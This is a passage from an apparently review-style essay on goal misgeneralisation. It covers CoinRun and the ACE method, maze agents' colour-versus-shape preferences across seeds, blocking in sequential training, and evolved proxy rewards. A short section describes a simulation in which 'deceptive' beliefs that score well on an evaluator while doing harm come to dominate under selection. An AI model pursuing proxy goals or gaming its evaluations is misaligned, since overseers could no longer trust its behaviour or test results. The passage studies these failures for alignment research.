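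Other scoring rules could have the same problem. Mead and colleagues describe one that scores a level by p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate in that level. This score is close to zero when the agent rarely succeeds, and the same factor slowed the two-weight learner's recovery. *PACE* (2026) scores a level by how much training on it changes the agent's parameters. An agent that always gets zero reward in a level learns little from it, so this score may also be low for levels where the agent reliably pursues the proxy. These are predictions from the formulas, and an experiment like that of Abdel Sadek and colleagues could test them.

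Even with a perfect estimate, the guarantee remains weak for agents that cannot see everything relevant. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) shows that this weakness can stall learning in practice, and proposes a refinement that keeps improving the agent in levels where improvement is still possible. The three gridworlds avoid this problem because the mouse sees the whole maze.

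### Keeping more than one reward hypothesis

Regret-based training needs a correct reward in the distinguishing levels. Stuart Armstrong and colleagues tried to avoid this requirement in an earlier paper, *CoinRun* (2023). They started from the usual training levels, where the coin is always at the right-hand end, and built an agent that considers two possible reward functions instead of settling on one.

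The Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation (ACE) first collects images of rewarded and unrewarded moments in training. The agent then explores 50 levels with randomly placed coins and saves images from them, without receiving any reward. ACE looks for two reward functions that both fit the training data but assign different rewards to the new images. It found one that rewarded reaching the right-hand end of the level and another that rewarded getting the coin.

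The researchers tried two ways of using this pair. A "prudent" agent pursued the average of the two rewards. For the other agent, a person looked at one typical image for each reward function and picked the correct one. This agent then trained for 100,000 steps on levels with randomly placed coins, using the chosen function as its reward. They tested the agents on 50,000 levels:

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
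|---|---|
| Random rightward moves | 55.5% |
| Ordinary training | 59.1% |
| ACE, average of both rewards | 65.4% |
| ACE, reward chosen by a person | 71.7% |

In one level, the ordinary agent left the coin behind and kept jumping against the right-hand wall, while the ACE agent turned back and collected it. This suggests that the improvement came at least partly from a different goal, not just from better jumping. But the paper's subtitle, *Solving Goal Misgeneralisation*, overstates the result, since the best agent missed the coin in more than a quarter of levels. There is also no score for an agent trained with the true reward on randomly placed coins, which would show how much room for improvement was left.

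Armstrong and colleagues write that their agent uses no new reward information. The agent receives no reward signal in the new levels, but a person chooses between two images, and that choice gives it one bit of information about the reward. The prudent agent does not need that bit, but it also depends on images from levels where pursuing the two goals leads to different behaviour.

The experiment gives only qualified support to the claim that ambiguous training data are not sufficient for goal misgeneralisation. The failure became less common even though the rewarded examples were as ambiguous as before, but ACE changed both the learner and the information available to it. The two-weight learner is a cleaner test because only the strength of the signals changed. ACE also shows that a learner can detect ambiguity in its training data and postpone choosing a goal until someone can settle the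 choice with little effort.

The 2023 paper described ACE as proprietary and gave few details. *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) describes the method for image and text classifiers. The method trains several classifiers to agree on the labelled examples, then finds the unlabelled examples on which they already disagree most and trains them to disagree more confidently there. A few labels from the new situation are enough to choose between the classifiers.

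ACE also depends on how often the features disagree, but in the unlabelled data. The user must supply a minimum rate of disagreement, and the method works poorly if the true rate is lower. In one test on bird photographs, the background usually, but not always, matched the type of bird. On the combination of bird and background that each method handled worst, ordinary training reached 51% accuracy. ACE reached 71% with an assumed minimum of 50%, but only 54% with an assumed minimum of 10%. The classifiers may also disagree about an irrelevant feature, in which case even the best of them might not match what the designer intended.

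## What the random seed, the features and earlier training change

When no training case distinguishes two goals, the reward can't determine which one the agent learns, so other factors must. Two studies of agents in small mazes varied such factors while keeping the same kind of reward. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained hundreds of agents that differed only in their random seed. Brown and Young varied the features of the goal object and what the agent had trained on before.

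### A hundred agents with different seeds

Ramanauskas and Şimşek started from Maze II, where an agent trained to reach a yellow line usually chose a yellow gem over a red line. Langosco and colleagues had seen consistent behaviour across several seeds. But in the original test, the software drew each maze at 512 × 512 pixels and shrank it to 64 × 64 before the agent received it. In a sample of 100 levels, this erased the line about half the time and the gem about 20% of the time, so some of the apparent preference for yellow may have come from agents that could not see the red line.

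Ramanauskas and Şimşek built a simpler version with 5 × 5 mazes, no dead ends, and objects in pure colours that were always large enough to see. Training an agent took about 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours, so they could train more than 1,000. In most of their setups, they trained 100 agents with the same reward, network and algorithm, then tested them all on the same 1,000 new levels. The seed determined both the starting weights and the training levels, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

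They measured skill by episode length. A trained agent took about 4 steps to reach an object, and one moving at random took 96. They measured preference by how often the agent reached one object before the other. An agent on its way to one object steps on the other by accident in about 20% of levels, so they counted 80% as a full preference.

Most of the first 100 agents preferred the yellow gem to the red line, as in Maze II, though several equally skilled agents had no preference. When the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many agents preferred the line to the yellow gem, while others still preferred the gem. Someone who had tested only with red lines would have concluded that these agents favour colour over shape, but the results with green lines suggest that the agents differ.

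### What the agents could see

The agent receives each image as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue light. Yellow is red and green together, with no blue. On a black background, the objects therefore look like this:

| Object | In the red channel | In the green channel |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (the training goal) | A line | A line |
| Yellow gem | A gem | A gem |
| Red line | A line | Nothing |
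| Green line | Nothing | A line |

An agent can earn every reward in training by using only the red or only the green colour channel. Suppose it uses only green. Given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, it can't see the line, so it goes to the gem, which looks like a preference for colour. When the choice is between a green line and a yellow gem, it can see both, and the line looks exactly like the yellow line it was trained to reach. If it goes to the line, that looks like a preference for shape. An agent that uses only red would do the opposite in both tests.

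The textured backgrounds were not equally bright in all three channels, so Ramanauskas and Şimşek tested this explanation by training 100 new agents with black backgrounds. The results for red and green lines became much more alike. When these agents had to choose between a red and a green line, they split roughly evenly. Many had no strong preference, presumably because they used both channels.

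The researchers then tested whether an agent's choice between the green and red lines predicted its choice between the yellow gem and the red line. If the channel explains both choices, agents that ignore the red line in one test should ignore it in the other. In a regression, the first preference accounted for 56% of the variation in the second (R² = 0.56), which is a lot for a single variable but less than the researchers had expected. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, which doesn't fit an agent that uses only one channel.

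Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background, where only the red channel shows the goal. Yellow and red lines are identical in that channel, so these agents should have treated them the same way. But when the choice was between a yellow line and a red gem, about half of the agents pursued the line and half pursued the gem. The researchers left this unexplained, but another of their tests may help explain it. Some of these agents chose a red line over a green or blue one in more than 80% of levels, as if they were avoiding the other line. The researchers suggest that the agents may have perceived green and blue lines as walls. A yellow line is also bright in the green channel, so perhaps some agents avoided it for the same reason.

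The natural description of the Maze II agent, "it wants yellow things", rested on one pair of objects and on a category from human vision. The network receives yellow only as numbers in two grids. To justify naming a goal, a researcher has to show that the name correctly predicts the agent's choices in tests where other plausible names would predict wrongly. Langosco and colleagues did some of this for CoinRun. They considered whether the agent was heading for the tall wall at the end of the level, and ran further experiments that favoured "move right".

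Research on image classifiers has had a similar problem. Many researchers believed that networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, were biased towards texture, because the networks usually followed texture when labelling images that combined the shape of one category with the texture of another. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) instead suppressed one feature at a time and found that the networks relied heavily on local shape. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) points out that images with conflicting cues show which cue a network follows, but not how much it ordinarily relies on each.

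### One agent in 512

Ramanauskas and Şimşek also trained 512 agents to reach a white line on a black background. White is bright in all three colour channels, so an agent can learn the task in more ways. They tested each agent on 11 pairs of objects and looked for unusual behaviour.

Only one of the 512 agents was highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. If these networks generally put colour before shape, most should have chosen the gem. A yellow line lacks only the blue channel, so most agents may have seen it as similar enough to the training goal. Two other agents did not prefer the white line to a yellow one, seemingly because they ignored blue. Another did worse than random movement when both lines were in a single channel.

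The strong preferences are real, although a search through 22 measurements for each of 512 agents is bound to find something odd, and the researchers dismiss one apparent case of circular preferences as a statistical artefact. Each test used 1,000 levels, so chance in the test would typically shift a preference by only a percentage point or two. The frequency of strong preferences is uncertain, because one case in 512 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 90. At a rate of 1 in 512, a researcher who trained ten agents would have about a 2% chance of seeing such a case.

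Ramanauskas and Şimşek ask whether similar outliers exist among frontier models, which are too expensive to train hundreds of times. Smaller language models provide some evidence. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein, 2025) compared 50 training runs of models with 14 million to 410 million parameters and found that training was mostly consistent, with a few outlier runs. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) found that larger models with different seeds became more alike again late in training, while smaller ones did not. Models that agree on ordinary text may still generalise differently, because the maze agents also behaved alike until a test separated the features of their goal.

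### Twelve goals and two stages of training

Brown and Young used 8 × 8 mazes in which the goal was a cross, plus, diamond or ring, coloured red, blue or black. The agent got a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and lost 0.1 for every other step. They trained one agent on each of the 12 possible goals for 3 million steps. They then made eight copies of each agent and trained each copy on a different red or black goal for another 3 million steps. This gave them 12 agents with one stage of training and 96 with two, or 108 in total.

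After training, they put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first, if either. The objects came in four colours and six shapes, including a colour and two shapes that had never been goals. That makes 24 objects and 276 possible pairs, and they ran 100 episodes for each pair.

Nothing in training required these choices to be consistent. To find out whether they were, Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, so that the probability of choosing A over B depends only on the difference between their scores:

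P(A over B) = 1/(1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

For example, if an agent chooses A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time, it should choose A over C about 88% of the time. Brown and Young fitted the scores to three-quarters of each agent's pairs and used them to predict which object would be chosen more often in the rest. Excluding near-ties, they were right for 89.73% of the held-out pairs. The preferences were therefore fairly coherent, but this doesn't establish whether they amount to a goal.

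On average, shape influenced the agents' preferences more than colour did. The cross had the strongest influence, and black, the colour of the walls, had the weakest. But preferences varied widely. An agent trained on a red cross preferred crosses to red objects, while an agent trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds.

Earlier training also affected the agents' preferences. An agent trained first on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds. The second stage neither rewarded nor penalised those preferences, because its mazes contained no blue objects or diamonds. Two-stage agents generally valued features of their first goal much more than comparable agents that had never trained on those features did.

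The result was different when the two goals shared a feature. An agent trained first on another red object and then on the red cross came to value red more strongly, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross. Going to red objects already earned the reward, so training did little to teach the agent about the new shape. The training curves fit this explanation. Performance often dropped when the goal changed, but sometimes it did not, because the agent already pursued a feature of the new goal.

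Psychologists call a similar effect in animals "blocking". If an animal has learned that a light predicts food, and a tone then always accompanies the light, the animal learns little about the tone. Because of blocking, when two goals share a feature, reversing the training stages can change which features the agent ends up valuing. Gradient starvation is a related effect within a single stage of training.

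### Predicting preferences from training

Brown and Young explain these patterns with a model they call latent policy gradients. Their networks have 4.8 million parameters, but the model represents an agent's preferences with only ten numbers, written as a vector w. An object is a list φ of ten ones and zeros that records which of the four colours and six shapes it has. The object's value to the agent is

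V = φ · Sw.

The vector Sw gives a value for each feature, and an object's value V is the value of its colour plus the value of its shape. S is the saliency matrix, which determines how quickly the agent learns to value each feature and how much training on one feature affects the value of another. When an object is alone in the maze, the model predicts that the agent will reach it with probability P = e^V/(1 + e^V).

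To simulate training, the model adjusts w by gradient ascent on P, with a bonus for staying uncertain. The size of the bonus depends on a number τ. The direction of steepest increase is

(1 − τV) × P(1 − P) × Sᵀφ,

where Sᵀ is S with its rows and columns swapped. The first factor is zero when V reaches 1/τ, so training stops there. The other important feature is that w always moves in the direction Sᵀφ, whatever its current value.

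All the settings of w that give the goal a value of exactly 1/τ form a hyperplane, the equivalent of a flat surface in ten dimensions. Training moves w to the nearest point on it, which mathematicians call a projection:

new w = old w + [(1/τ − old V)/‖Sᵀφ‖²] × Sᵀφ.

A second stage of training starts from the w that the first stage produced and projects it onto the hyperplane for the new goal. Old values persist because this projection changes w in only one direction. Blocking occurs because, if the new goal already has a high value, w starts close to the new hyperplane and hardly moves.

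The two-weight learner closely resembles this model. Its updates contain the same factor P(1 − P) and also go in a fixed direction, set by the signal strengths a and b instead of the saliency matrix. It has no bonus for uncertainty, so its weights never stop growing.

The matrix SSᵀ measures how similar two objects are to the learner. If w starts at zero, training on a goal φ gives another object φ′ a value proportional to φ′ · SSᵀφ. The diagonal entries of SSᵀ measure the strength of each feature. These are the fitted strengths for the features that appeared in training goals:

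| Feature | Strength |
|---|---|
| Cross | 8.9 |
| Ring | 6.1 |
| Plus | 6.1 |
| Blue | 4.8 |
| Red | 4.5 |
| Diamond | 3.5 |
| Black | 1.6 |

Red and blue are both stronger than the diamond, so "shape over colour" is true on average but not for every pair of features.

The next table shows how blocking works, using the projection formula with Brown and Young's fitted τ of 0.698, which makes the target value 1.43. For simplicity, w starts at zero, although it starts slightly below zero in their fitted model.

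| Training | Value of red | Value of cross | Value of diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.47 | 0.97 | −0.05 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.07 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.03 | 0.82 | 0.40 |

In the first two rows, the values for red and cross add up to 1.43, so both agents value the red cross equally. They would behave alike in mazes that contain only a red cross. Given a blue cross and a red ring, however, they could choose different objects because of their different histories.

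Brown and Young fitted the model to 298 agents, including 190 that had trained in additional pipelines with a distractor object in the maze. The model has 57 parameters in total, shared by all the agents. The mismatch between its predictions and the observed choices was 0.151, compared with 0.368 for random guessing and 0.125 for the best possible model that adds up feature values separately for each agent. It predicted the preferred object in about 88% of clear-cut pairs, or 79% excluding episodes in which the agent reached neither object.

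In a more demanding test, the model was fitted only to agents with one stage of training and then used to predict the preferences of agents with two. The model scored 0.185, compared with 0.264 for a version that used only the latest goal. An observer can therefore measure this learner's bias in simple cases and use it to predict more complicated ones, at least with the same network and similar mazes.

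The order of training has a real effect, but it accounts for little of the overall variation, less than you would expect from the individual examples. A version of the model that ignored order scored 0.153 on the full data, almost as well as the original.

Brown and Young tested one architecture, one algorithm and one kind of maze, and they trained each pipeline with a single seed. They argue that having many related pipelines serves much the same purpose as using extra seeds. This is reasonable for averages. For example, red and blue each occupy one colour channel, so the network should treat them similarly, and their fitted strengths are close. The argument is weaker for comparisons between individual agents. Ramanauskas and Şimşek's agents had different preferences after the same training, so the contrast between the red-cross agent and the red-diamond agent could be partly due to chance.

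### Why the two studies disagree about colour and shape

Ramanauskas and Şimşek began with agents that seemed to prefer colour, while Brown and Young found that shape was stronger on average. Their setups differ in several ways:

| | Ramanauskas and Şimşek | Brown and Young |
|---|---|---|
| Maze | 5 × 5 | 8 × 8 |
| Image the agent receives | 64 × 64 pixels | 128 × 128 pixels |
| Network | IMPALA | A standard network with three convolutional layers |
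| Main training goals | A yellow, red or white line | 12 combinations of colour and shape |
| Agents per setup | 100 or 512 | 1 |
| Measure of preference | Individual pairs of objects | Scores fitted across 276 pairs |

Nobody has changed these one at a time, so we can't tell which of them matter. The choice of objects probably explains part of the disagreement. Yellow uses the red and green channels, so a red or green line shares one with the training goal. Brown and Young's red and blue objects share no channel. The choice of shape also matters, because they might have reported that colour dominates if they had used only diamonds.

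Brown and Young attribute the networks' strong preference for shape to the inductive biases of convolutional networks, the type of image network they used. They cite two earlier papers, neither of which is strong evidence for this. One of them, *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks* (Ritter, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), found a preference for shape over colour, but in networks that had already trained on ImageNet. The strength of that preference also varied greatly between seeds, even though the networks classified images almost equally well.

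Feinman and Lake (2018), in *Learning Inductive Biases with Simple Neural Networks*, showed that the training labels can create such a preference. Networks that learned to name objects by shape went on to group new objects by shape. Networks that learned to name them by colour developed a colour bias, and needed less data. Before any training, the convolutional network matched objects by colour 42% of the time, by shape 38% and by texture 20%. Here too, the encoding of the image affected the apparent preference, because an untrained network already favoured shape when texture was part of the colour channels. Feinman and Lake had therefore put texture in a separate fourth channel.

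In other experiments, the seed made little difference. Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, trained classifiers on images where colour, shape, size and orientation all predicted the label perfectly. Three types of network consistently relied mainly on colour across ten random starts. The seed may matter most when two solutions are about equally easy to learn, as with the red and green channels of a yellow line, whereas almost every seed may lead to the same solution when it is much easier than the others.

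The same optimisation pressure can therefore produce different goals, depending on the learner, chance and earlier training. For Ramanauskas and Şimşek's agents, someone who knew the reward, the network, the algorithm and the distribution of levels could predict only how likely each goal is. For Brown and Young's two-stage agents, they would also need to know what the first stage was, which good performance on the latest goal does not reveal. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) reports a comparable effect in language models that performed alike after fine-tuning but had seen different data late in their initial training. Identical further training changed the tendency to refuse requests more in some of these models than in others.

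## Simulated evolution, where selection is the only pressure

In nearly all the experiments so far, researchers wrote the reward that the agent learned from. Animals learn partly from pleasure and pain, which natural selection shaped because animals with useful likes and dislikes left more descendants. Simulated evolution can therefore test whether selection for success is enough to give agents drives for things other than success itself.

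In these simulations, fitness, an agent's reproductive success, takes the place of the intended goal, and a proxy is anything else the agent finds rewarding. Selection changes the inherited reward from one generation to the next, while learning changes behaviour within a single life.

### Choosing a reward by the fitness it produces

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, separated these processes. They kept the way an agent learns fixed, ran it for a whole lifetime with each reward function, and measured its fitness F(h), where h is everything that happened in that lifetime. They defined the optimal reward function as the one with the highest average F(h) over a set of environments. To find it, they tried every combination of a limited set of reward values, without simulating births or mutations. Niekum (2010), in *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement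 Learning*, replaced this search with genetic programming, which breeds and mutates small programs.

In the first experiment, an agent lives for 75,000 steps in a 6 × 6 grid with food in one corner and water in another. Eating relieves hunger for one step, and each step without hunger adds 1 to fitness. Drinking doesn't add to fitness, but a thirsty agent can't eat. After a drink, the agent has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty again at each step. The locations of the food and water change between lives, so the agent has to learn where they are.

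Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions. This one produced the most fitness:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

Reward functions that simply followed fitness would have the same value in both columns. Every reward function that did better than the best of these penalised thirst in hungry agents. The ideal penalty was 0.04, the difference between the two values in the top row. Some other reward functions kept the agent free of thirst for much more of its life, but the agent ate too little.

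In the second experiment, food is inside two boxes. The agent has to open a closed box and eat on the very next step, before the food escapes. In one version, the boxes are empty for the first 10,000 steps of the agent's 20,000-step life, so nothing it does then can raise its fitness. The best of 54,000 reward functions gave a hungry agent −0.01 when a box was half open and −0.05 otherwise, so the agent got a higher reward for opening empty boxes. When food appeared, it had already learned where the boxes were and how to open them, while an agent whose reward followed fitness still had to learn this.

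### Why rewarding something else can work better

*Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Lewis and colleagues, 2010) added a third world, where the gap was widest. A bird searches three dead-end corridors for a worm that it can see only when it reaches the same square. Once it eats the worm, another appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. The bird plans its moves with a model learned from experience, but the model is built on the false assumption that the current observation contains everything relevant. After eating a worm in one place, the bird expects to find another there.

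The researchers searched over rewards with two parts, one for eating and one for novelty. The novelty part depends on c, the number of steps since the bird last made the same move in the same situation:

reward = A × (1 if the bird has just eaten, otherwise 0) + B × (1 − 1/c).

| Reward | A | B | Worms eaten in 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eating only | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| None, so the bird moves at random | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
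| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

The bird rewarded only for worms usually got stuck, and did far worse than a bird with no reward at all. The best reward function gave the bird 0.89 for a move it had not made for ten steps, about six times as much as for a worm.

This advantage comes from the bird's limitations. A bird that remembered which corridors it had visited since its last meal could plan a proper search for worms and would not need a taste for novelty. The agent in the box world is limited by its short life. Singh and colleagues point out that a reward that followed fitness would be enough if the agent had unlimited time in an unchanging environment and an algorithm certain to find the best policy. Within one life, though, the agent may have to open a box and eat promptly by chance before it learns anything from food. A reward for opening boxes gives it an earlier signal, much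 as keys did in Keys and Chests.

The economists Samuelson and Swinkels, whom the paper quotes, reached the same conclusion about people. An agent that fully understood the causes of reproductive success would do best by trying to maximise its number of descendants, but one without that understanding does better if it also values intermediate steps, such as eating and sex.

These results show that the account of optimisation pressure given so far needs correcting. Training merely failed to remove the proxy in the mazes with cheese in the corner, but in the worlds of Singh and colleagues, rewarding the proxy increased fitness. Selection therefore favoured that reward, and a more thorough search would only have found it more reliably.

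The difference arises because selection here acts on a reward function and only indirectly on behaviour. If selection acted directly on complete policies, a policy that wasted time on novelty could never beat the fittest one. But because the learner is limited, the reward function that leads it to the fittest behaviour may reward something other than fitness.

### What would happen after a change of world

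Neither paper demonstrates goal misgeneralisation, because the researchers scored each reward function only in the kind of world they had used to choose it. Their published values still allow some predictions.

Suppose the worm always reappeared immediately in the same place. The fittest behaviour would be to stay there and eat at every step. But the best reward from the original world would give the bird only 0.147 per step for this, because repeating the same move has no novelty. A tour of all three corridors takes 16 different moves, each worth about 0.93. We should therefore expect the bird to keep exploring and eat far less than it could. It would competently pursue the wrong thing, even though its inherited reward was selected using an accurate count of worms.

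The drinking agent would probably cope better if thirst stopped interfering with eating. Its reward for eating while thirsty is 1.0, so it would gain far more by staying at the food than by avoiding a thirst penalty of 0.04. It might keep fetching water out of habit, but further learning should correct this. A proxy that selection has favoured can thus be harmless after one change and harmful after another, depending on its strength relative to the rest of the reward.

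In both worlds, the best reward still included eating, so selection had added a proxy to the original goal without replacing it. Selection also tuned the proxy's strength to details of the world, such as how quickly thirst returned, so the same balance could easily be wrong in another world.

### Inherited values that stop mattering

Singh and colleagues still had to define fitness, but Ackley and Littman (1992), in *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, used no fitness function. Genes in their simulation spread only if the agents carrying them survive and reproduce. The agents live on a grid with food, predators and hiding places. An agent needs energy to stay alive and can reproduce once it has stored enough, either by copying its genes with some mutations or by mixing them with a neighbour's.

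Each agent has two neural networks. The evaluation network scores the agent's present situation (Mitchell and Forrest, 1993, *Genetic Algorithms and Artificial Life*). The agent inherits this network and never changes it. The action network chooses moves, starting from inherited weights that the agent adjusts throughout its life. Learning makes a move more likely if the score rises after it, and less likely if the score falls. The evaluation network thus works as an inherited reward function.

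Populations with both learning and evolution lasted longest on average before dying out. Those with learning alone came close, and those with evolution alone were far behind. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026), in *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, criticise the original paper for giving no statistical tests and too few details for others to repeat it. They rebuilt the world and ran 4,000 trials of each kind of agent, with a limit of 2,000 steps:

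| Agents | Mean survival of the population, in steps |
|---|---|
| Learning and evolution | 1,075 |
| Learning only | 1,015 |
| Fixed weights, no learning or evolution | 905 |
| Random movement | 864 |
| Evolution only | 837 |

The three main groups ranked in the same order as in the original study. But evolution alone did no better than random movement, so selection had achieved little on its own in such short trials. The trials are probably also too short to check Ackley and Littman's more interesting observation about how values change over many generations.

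Ackley and Littman compared the genes for valuing food with the genes for approaching it. Early in a run, the value genes hardly differed between agents, while the action genes varied. Agents had to learn to approach food, and could only learn this if they inherited the judgement that being near food is good. Later, agents approached food from birth, so the action genes had become uniform and the value genes varied more. Ackley and Littman interpret this as a form of the Baldwin effect, in which behaviour that animals first had to learn gradually becomes innate.

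Inborn behaviour, not learning, made the inherited value redundant. Once an agent approaches food by instinct, a mutation that weakens its liking for food does it little harm, and selection no longer removes such mutations efficiently. There must be a limit, because an agent that strongly disliked food would learn to avoid it and might starve. Within that limit, a range of values can persist because they produce similar behaviour in the present world. Those differences in values could affect behaviour in a new world where the old instinct failed and agents had to learn again. Mitchell and Forrest caution that nobody had fully analysed the effect or measured its strength.

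The evaluation network also had an easy task. Batali and Grundy (1996) note in *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation* that the network's inputs included the agent's health and energy, which largely determine whether it dies or reproduces. They built more abstract worlds with 16 states and four actions, where no input was labelled as important. In one, each state is a string of four binary digits and each action flips one digit. States with two 1s add to fitness, and states with more than two reduce it. An agent has to inherit some way of judging which states are good.

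In some of these simulations, populations evolved fairly accurate judgements that also tended to contain systematic distortions, which often made behaviour more adaptive. Some distortions made important features of the world easier to learn, and others encoded a useful strategy directly. This agrees with what Singh and colleagues later found by exhaustive search, although here the proxies arose through reproduction and mutation. The outcome varied considerably with the world and the agent's design.

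### Drifting rewards and imperfect tests

Selection takes many generations to adjust a reward, and the world may change in the meantime. Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek (2020), in *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this happens even without any outside change. Each agent's surroundings include the other agents, so when they evolve new behaviour, the actions that lead to reproduction change too. If they are right, an evolving population can produce its own distribution shift. A reward that once matched fitness can then stop matching it, and there may be no fixed reward for evolution to settle on.

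This problem motivated the paper, but the paper did not measure it. Abrantes and colleagues avoided it by giving their agents a fixed reward for the survival and reproduction of their genes, including copies carried by relatives. They acknowledge that only someone who controls a simulation can supply such a reward. In two simple environments, their agents became better at surviving and reproducing than agents from a leading evolutionary algorithm. A designer who can define and measure fitness therefore does not always need an evolved proxy.

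Some simulations that seem to show evolution going wrong are cases of reward misspecification. In *Learning benefits evolution if sex gives pleasure* (Griffioen, Smit and Eiben, 2008), agents could decide whether to mate, and they learned from a reward based on energy. They became less likely to mate, and the researchers solved the problem by rewarding mating as well. The designers' original reward had left out something essential to reproduction, so the simulation does not show that correct feedback can produce a wrong goal.

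The same objection applies to *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026). Each model in this simulation is just a collection of "beliefs". Each belief has one number for its true value to the world and another for how favourably an evaluator judges it. Models that score better on the evaluator's test are more likely to contribute to the next generation. Eicher calls a belief deceptive if it scores well but does harm, though nothing in the simulation intends to deceive anyone.

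When true value and test score were unrelated, a quarter of the beliefs were deceptive at the start and about 35% were deceptive after selection. The share rose because selection removes low-scoring beliefs whether or not they are harmful, so harmful beliefs with high scores make up more of those that remain. When true value and test score matched perfectly, no deceptive beliefs remained. In the test that varied the strength of selection, the final share stayed between 19% and 21%, but stronger selection reached it sooner.

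In a later version, Eicher drew beliefs from beneficial, neutral and deceptive groups. The deceptive group supplied 10% of the initial beliefs, and about 32% of the beliefs in the final population were deceptive. These figures are not directly comparable, because some beliefs from the other groups also score well while doing harm. The increase is therefore probably smaller than it looks. Large reductions in deception required combining better evaluators, tests that change, and mutation.

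Eicher's results show what happens when a test rewards the wrong things. The harmful models score well on the measure used to select them, which is Langosco and colleagues' criterion for misspecification. The simulation also never puts the models in a new situation, where a difference between goals could first appear.

### Human evolution as evidence

People who worry about advanced AI often point to human evolution as a real case of the same failure. Natural selection favoured genes with high inclusive genetic fitness, meaning those that left more copies of themselves, including copies in relatives. It produced people who want food, sex, love and status rather than fitness itself. In their ancestors' world, satisfying these desires usually led to surviving children, but with contraception people can now satisfy them without having children, and often do. Human abilities carried over to the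 modern world and even grew there, but people do not use them to maximise fitness. The proposed lesson is that optimising a system for one simple measure, however hard, need not make it pursue that measure.

Critics object that inclusive fitness was never a target. It describes how strongly selection favours a trait, and the favoured traits change with the circumstances. Selection may favour bacteria that make a toxin and its antidote at one time, and bacteria that make neither at another. On this view, there was no constant goal for humans to abandon. Critics add that people still do much of what selection favoured, since they eat, make friends and explore, and most want children. And while evolution could only give early humans a collection of drives, AI developers can train a system towards one explicit goal from the start.

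Defenders reply that the argument requires only drives that once reliably produced something selection favoured and no longer do, not a single target. They also distinguish drives by how closely each one specifies behaviour. The drive to breathe allows little variation, while curiosity and the fear of death leave people to work out what to do, and so can lead to unprecedented actions such as the eradication of smallpox. Critics answer that the behaviour was new but the value behind it was familiar, since an ancient listener would easily understand why someone would want to destroy a disease.

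Much of this disagreement is about the size of the change. Both sides largely accept that drives can stop producing the outcomes they were selected for when circumstances change. The stronger claim, that a capable system will by default end up pursuing something catastrophically different, does not follow from falling birth rates. *Biomimetic alignment* asks whether evolution has already solved something like the alignment problem, since animals' brains are vastly more capable than the genes that build them.

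Human history is weak evidence on either claim, because it happened once and many things changed together. Nobody can rerun it with longer lives or better foresight to see whether people would still evolve a love of sweet food, but simulations allow this kind of comparison. In those of Singh and colleagues, fitness is also an explicit score, so the objection that there was no target does not apply. They show that selection on a correct score can favour a proxy. They also identify a cause that the human analogy only suggests, which is that the learner has too little time, memory or understanding to work well from the score alone.

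This mechanism applies to AI training only if the system being selected contains a learner or planner, so that what the system wants affects how well it learns or plans. The CoinRun agent has no memory and training adjusts its policy directly, so a helpful inherited drive cannot explain why it runs past the coin. An agent that keeps learning while it acts is a closer match. For such an agent, a perfectly accurate score would not remove the advantage of a proxy, but a longer life or a better memory might.

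## Whether a very simple agent can be said to have a goal

The CoinRun agent has no memory and turns each screen image into a move. "Run to the right-hand end" is an observer's description of the result, and a sceptic could call the same behaviour a habit. If the agent has only learned to press "right" and to jump when something is in the way, it has no goal that could be wrong, and its failure is an ordinary failure to generalise. The objection is stronger for simpler agents. The two-weight learner makes only one choice, so saying that it follows the proxy adds nothing to a description of its weights.

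Whether we call an agent's behaviour a goal or a habit has practical consequences. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with two learned parts, one that predicts the results of its actions and one that scores those results. If the agent fails because it predicts badly, better predictions will help. If its scores are biased, better predictions will make it more competent at the wrong thing. A habit doesn't separate skill from aim, so more skill wouldn't make the agent better at pursuing a wrong aim.

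### Comparing two explanations of a path

Langosco and colleagues answer the objection with a calculation from *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018). The calculation is based on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's observation that we predict some systems best from their mechanics and others best by treating them as if they had beliefs and desires. Orseau and colleagues call a system a device if we describe it by a rule from inputs to outputs, and an agent if we describe it by what it optimises. A falling stone is easier to describe as a device. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "start heating when it is too cold" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. The network that picks moves in the Go program AlphaGo only reacts to the board, but "it wants to win" is a far shorter description of it than a list of its weights. The CoinRun agent's lack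 of memory therefore doesn't settle whether it has a goal.

Let τ be the path that an observer has recorded. The calculation finds how probable τ is under each type of explanation:

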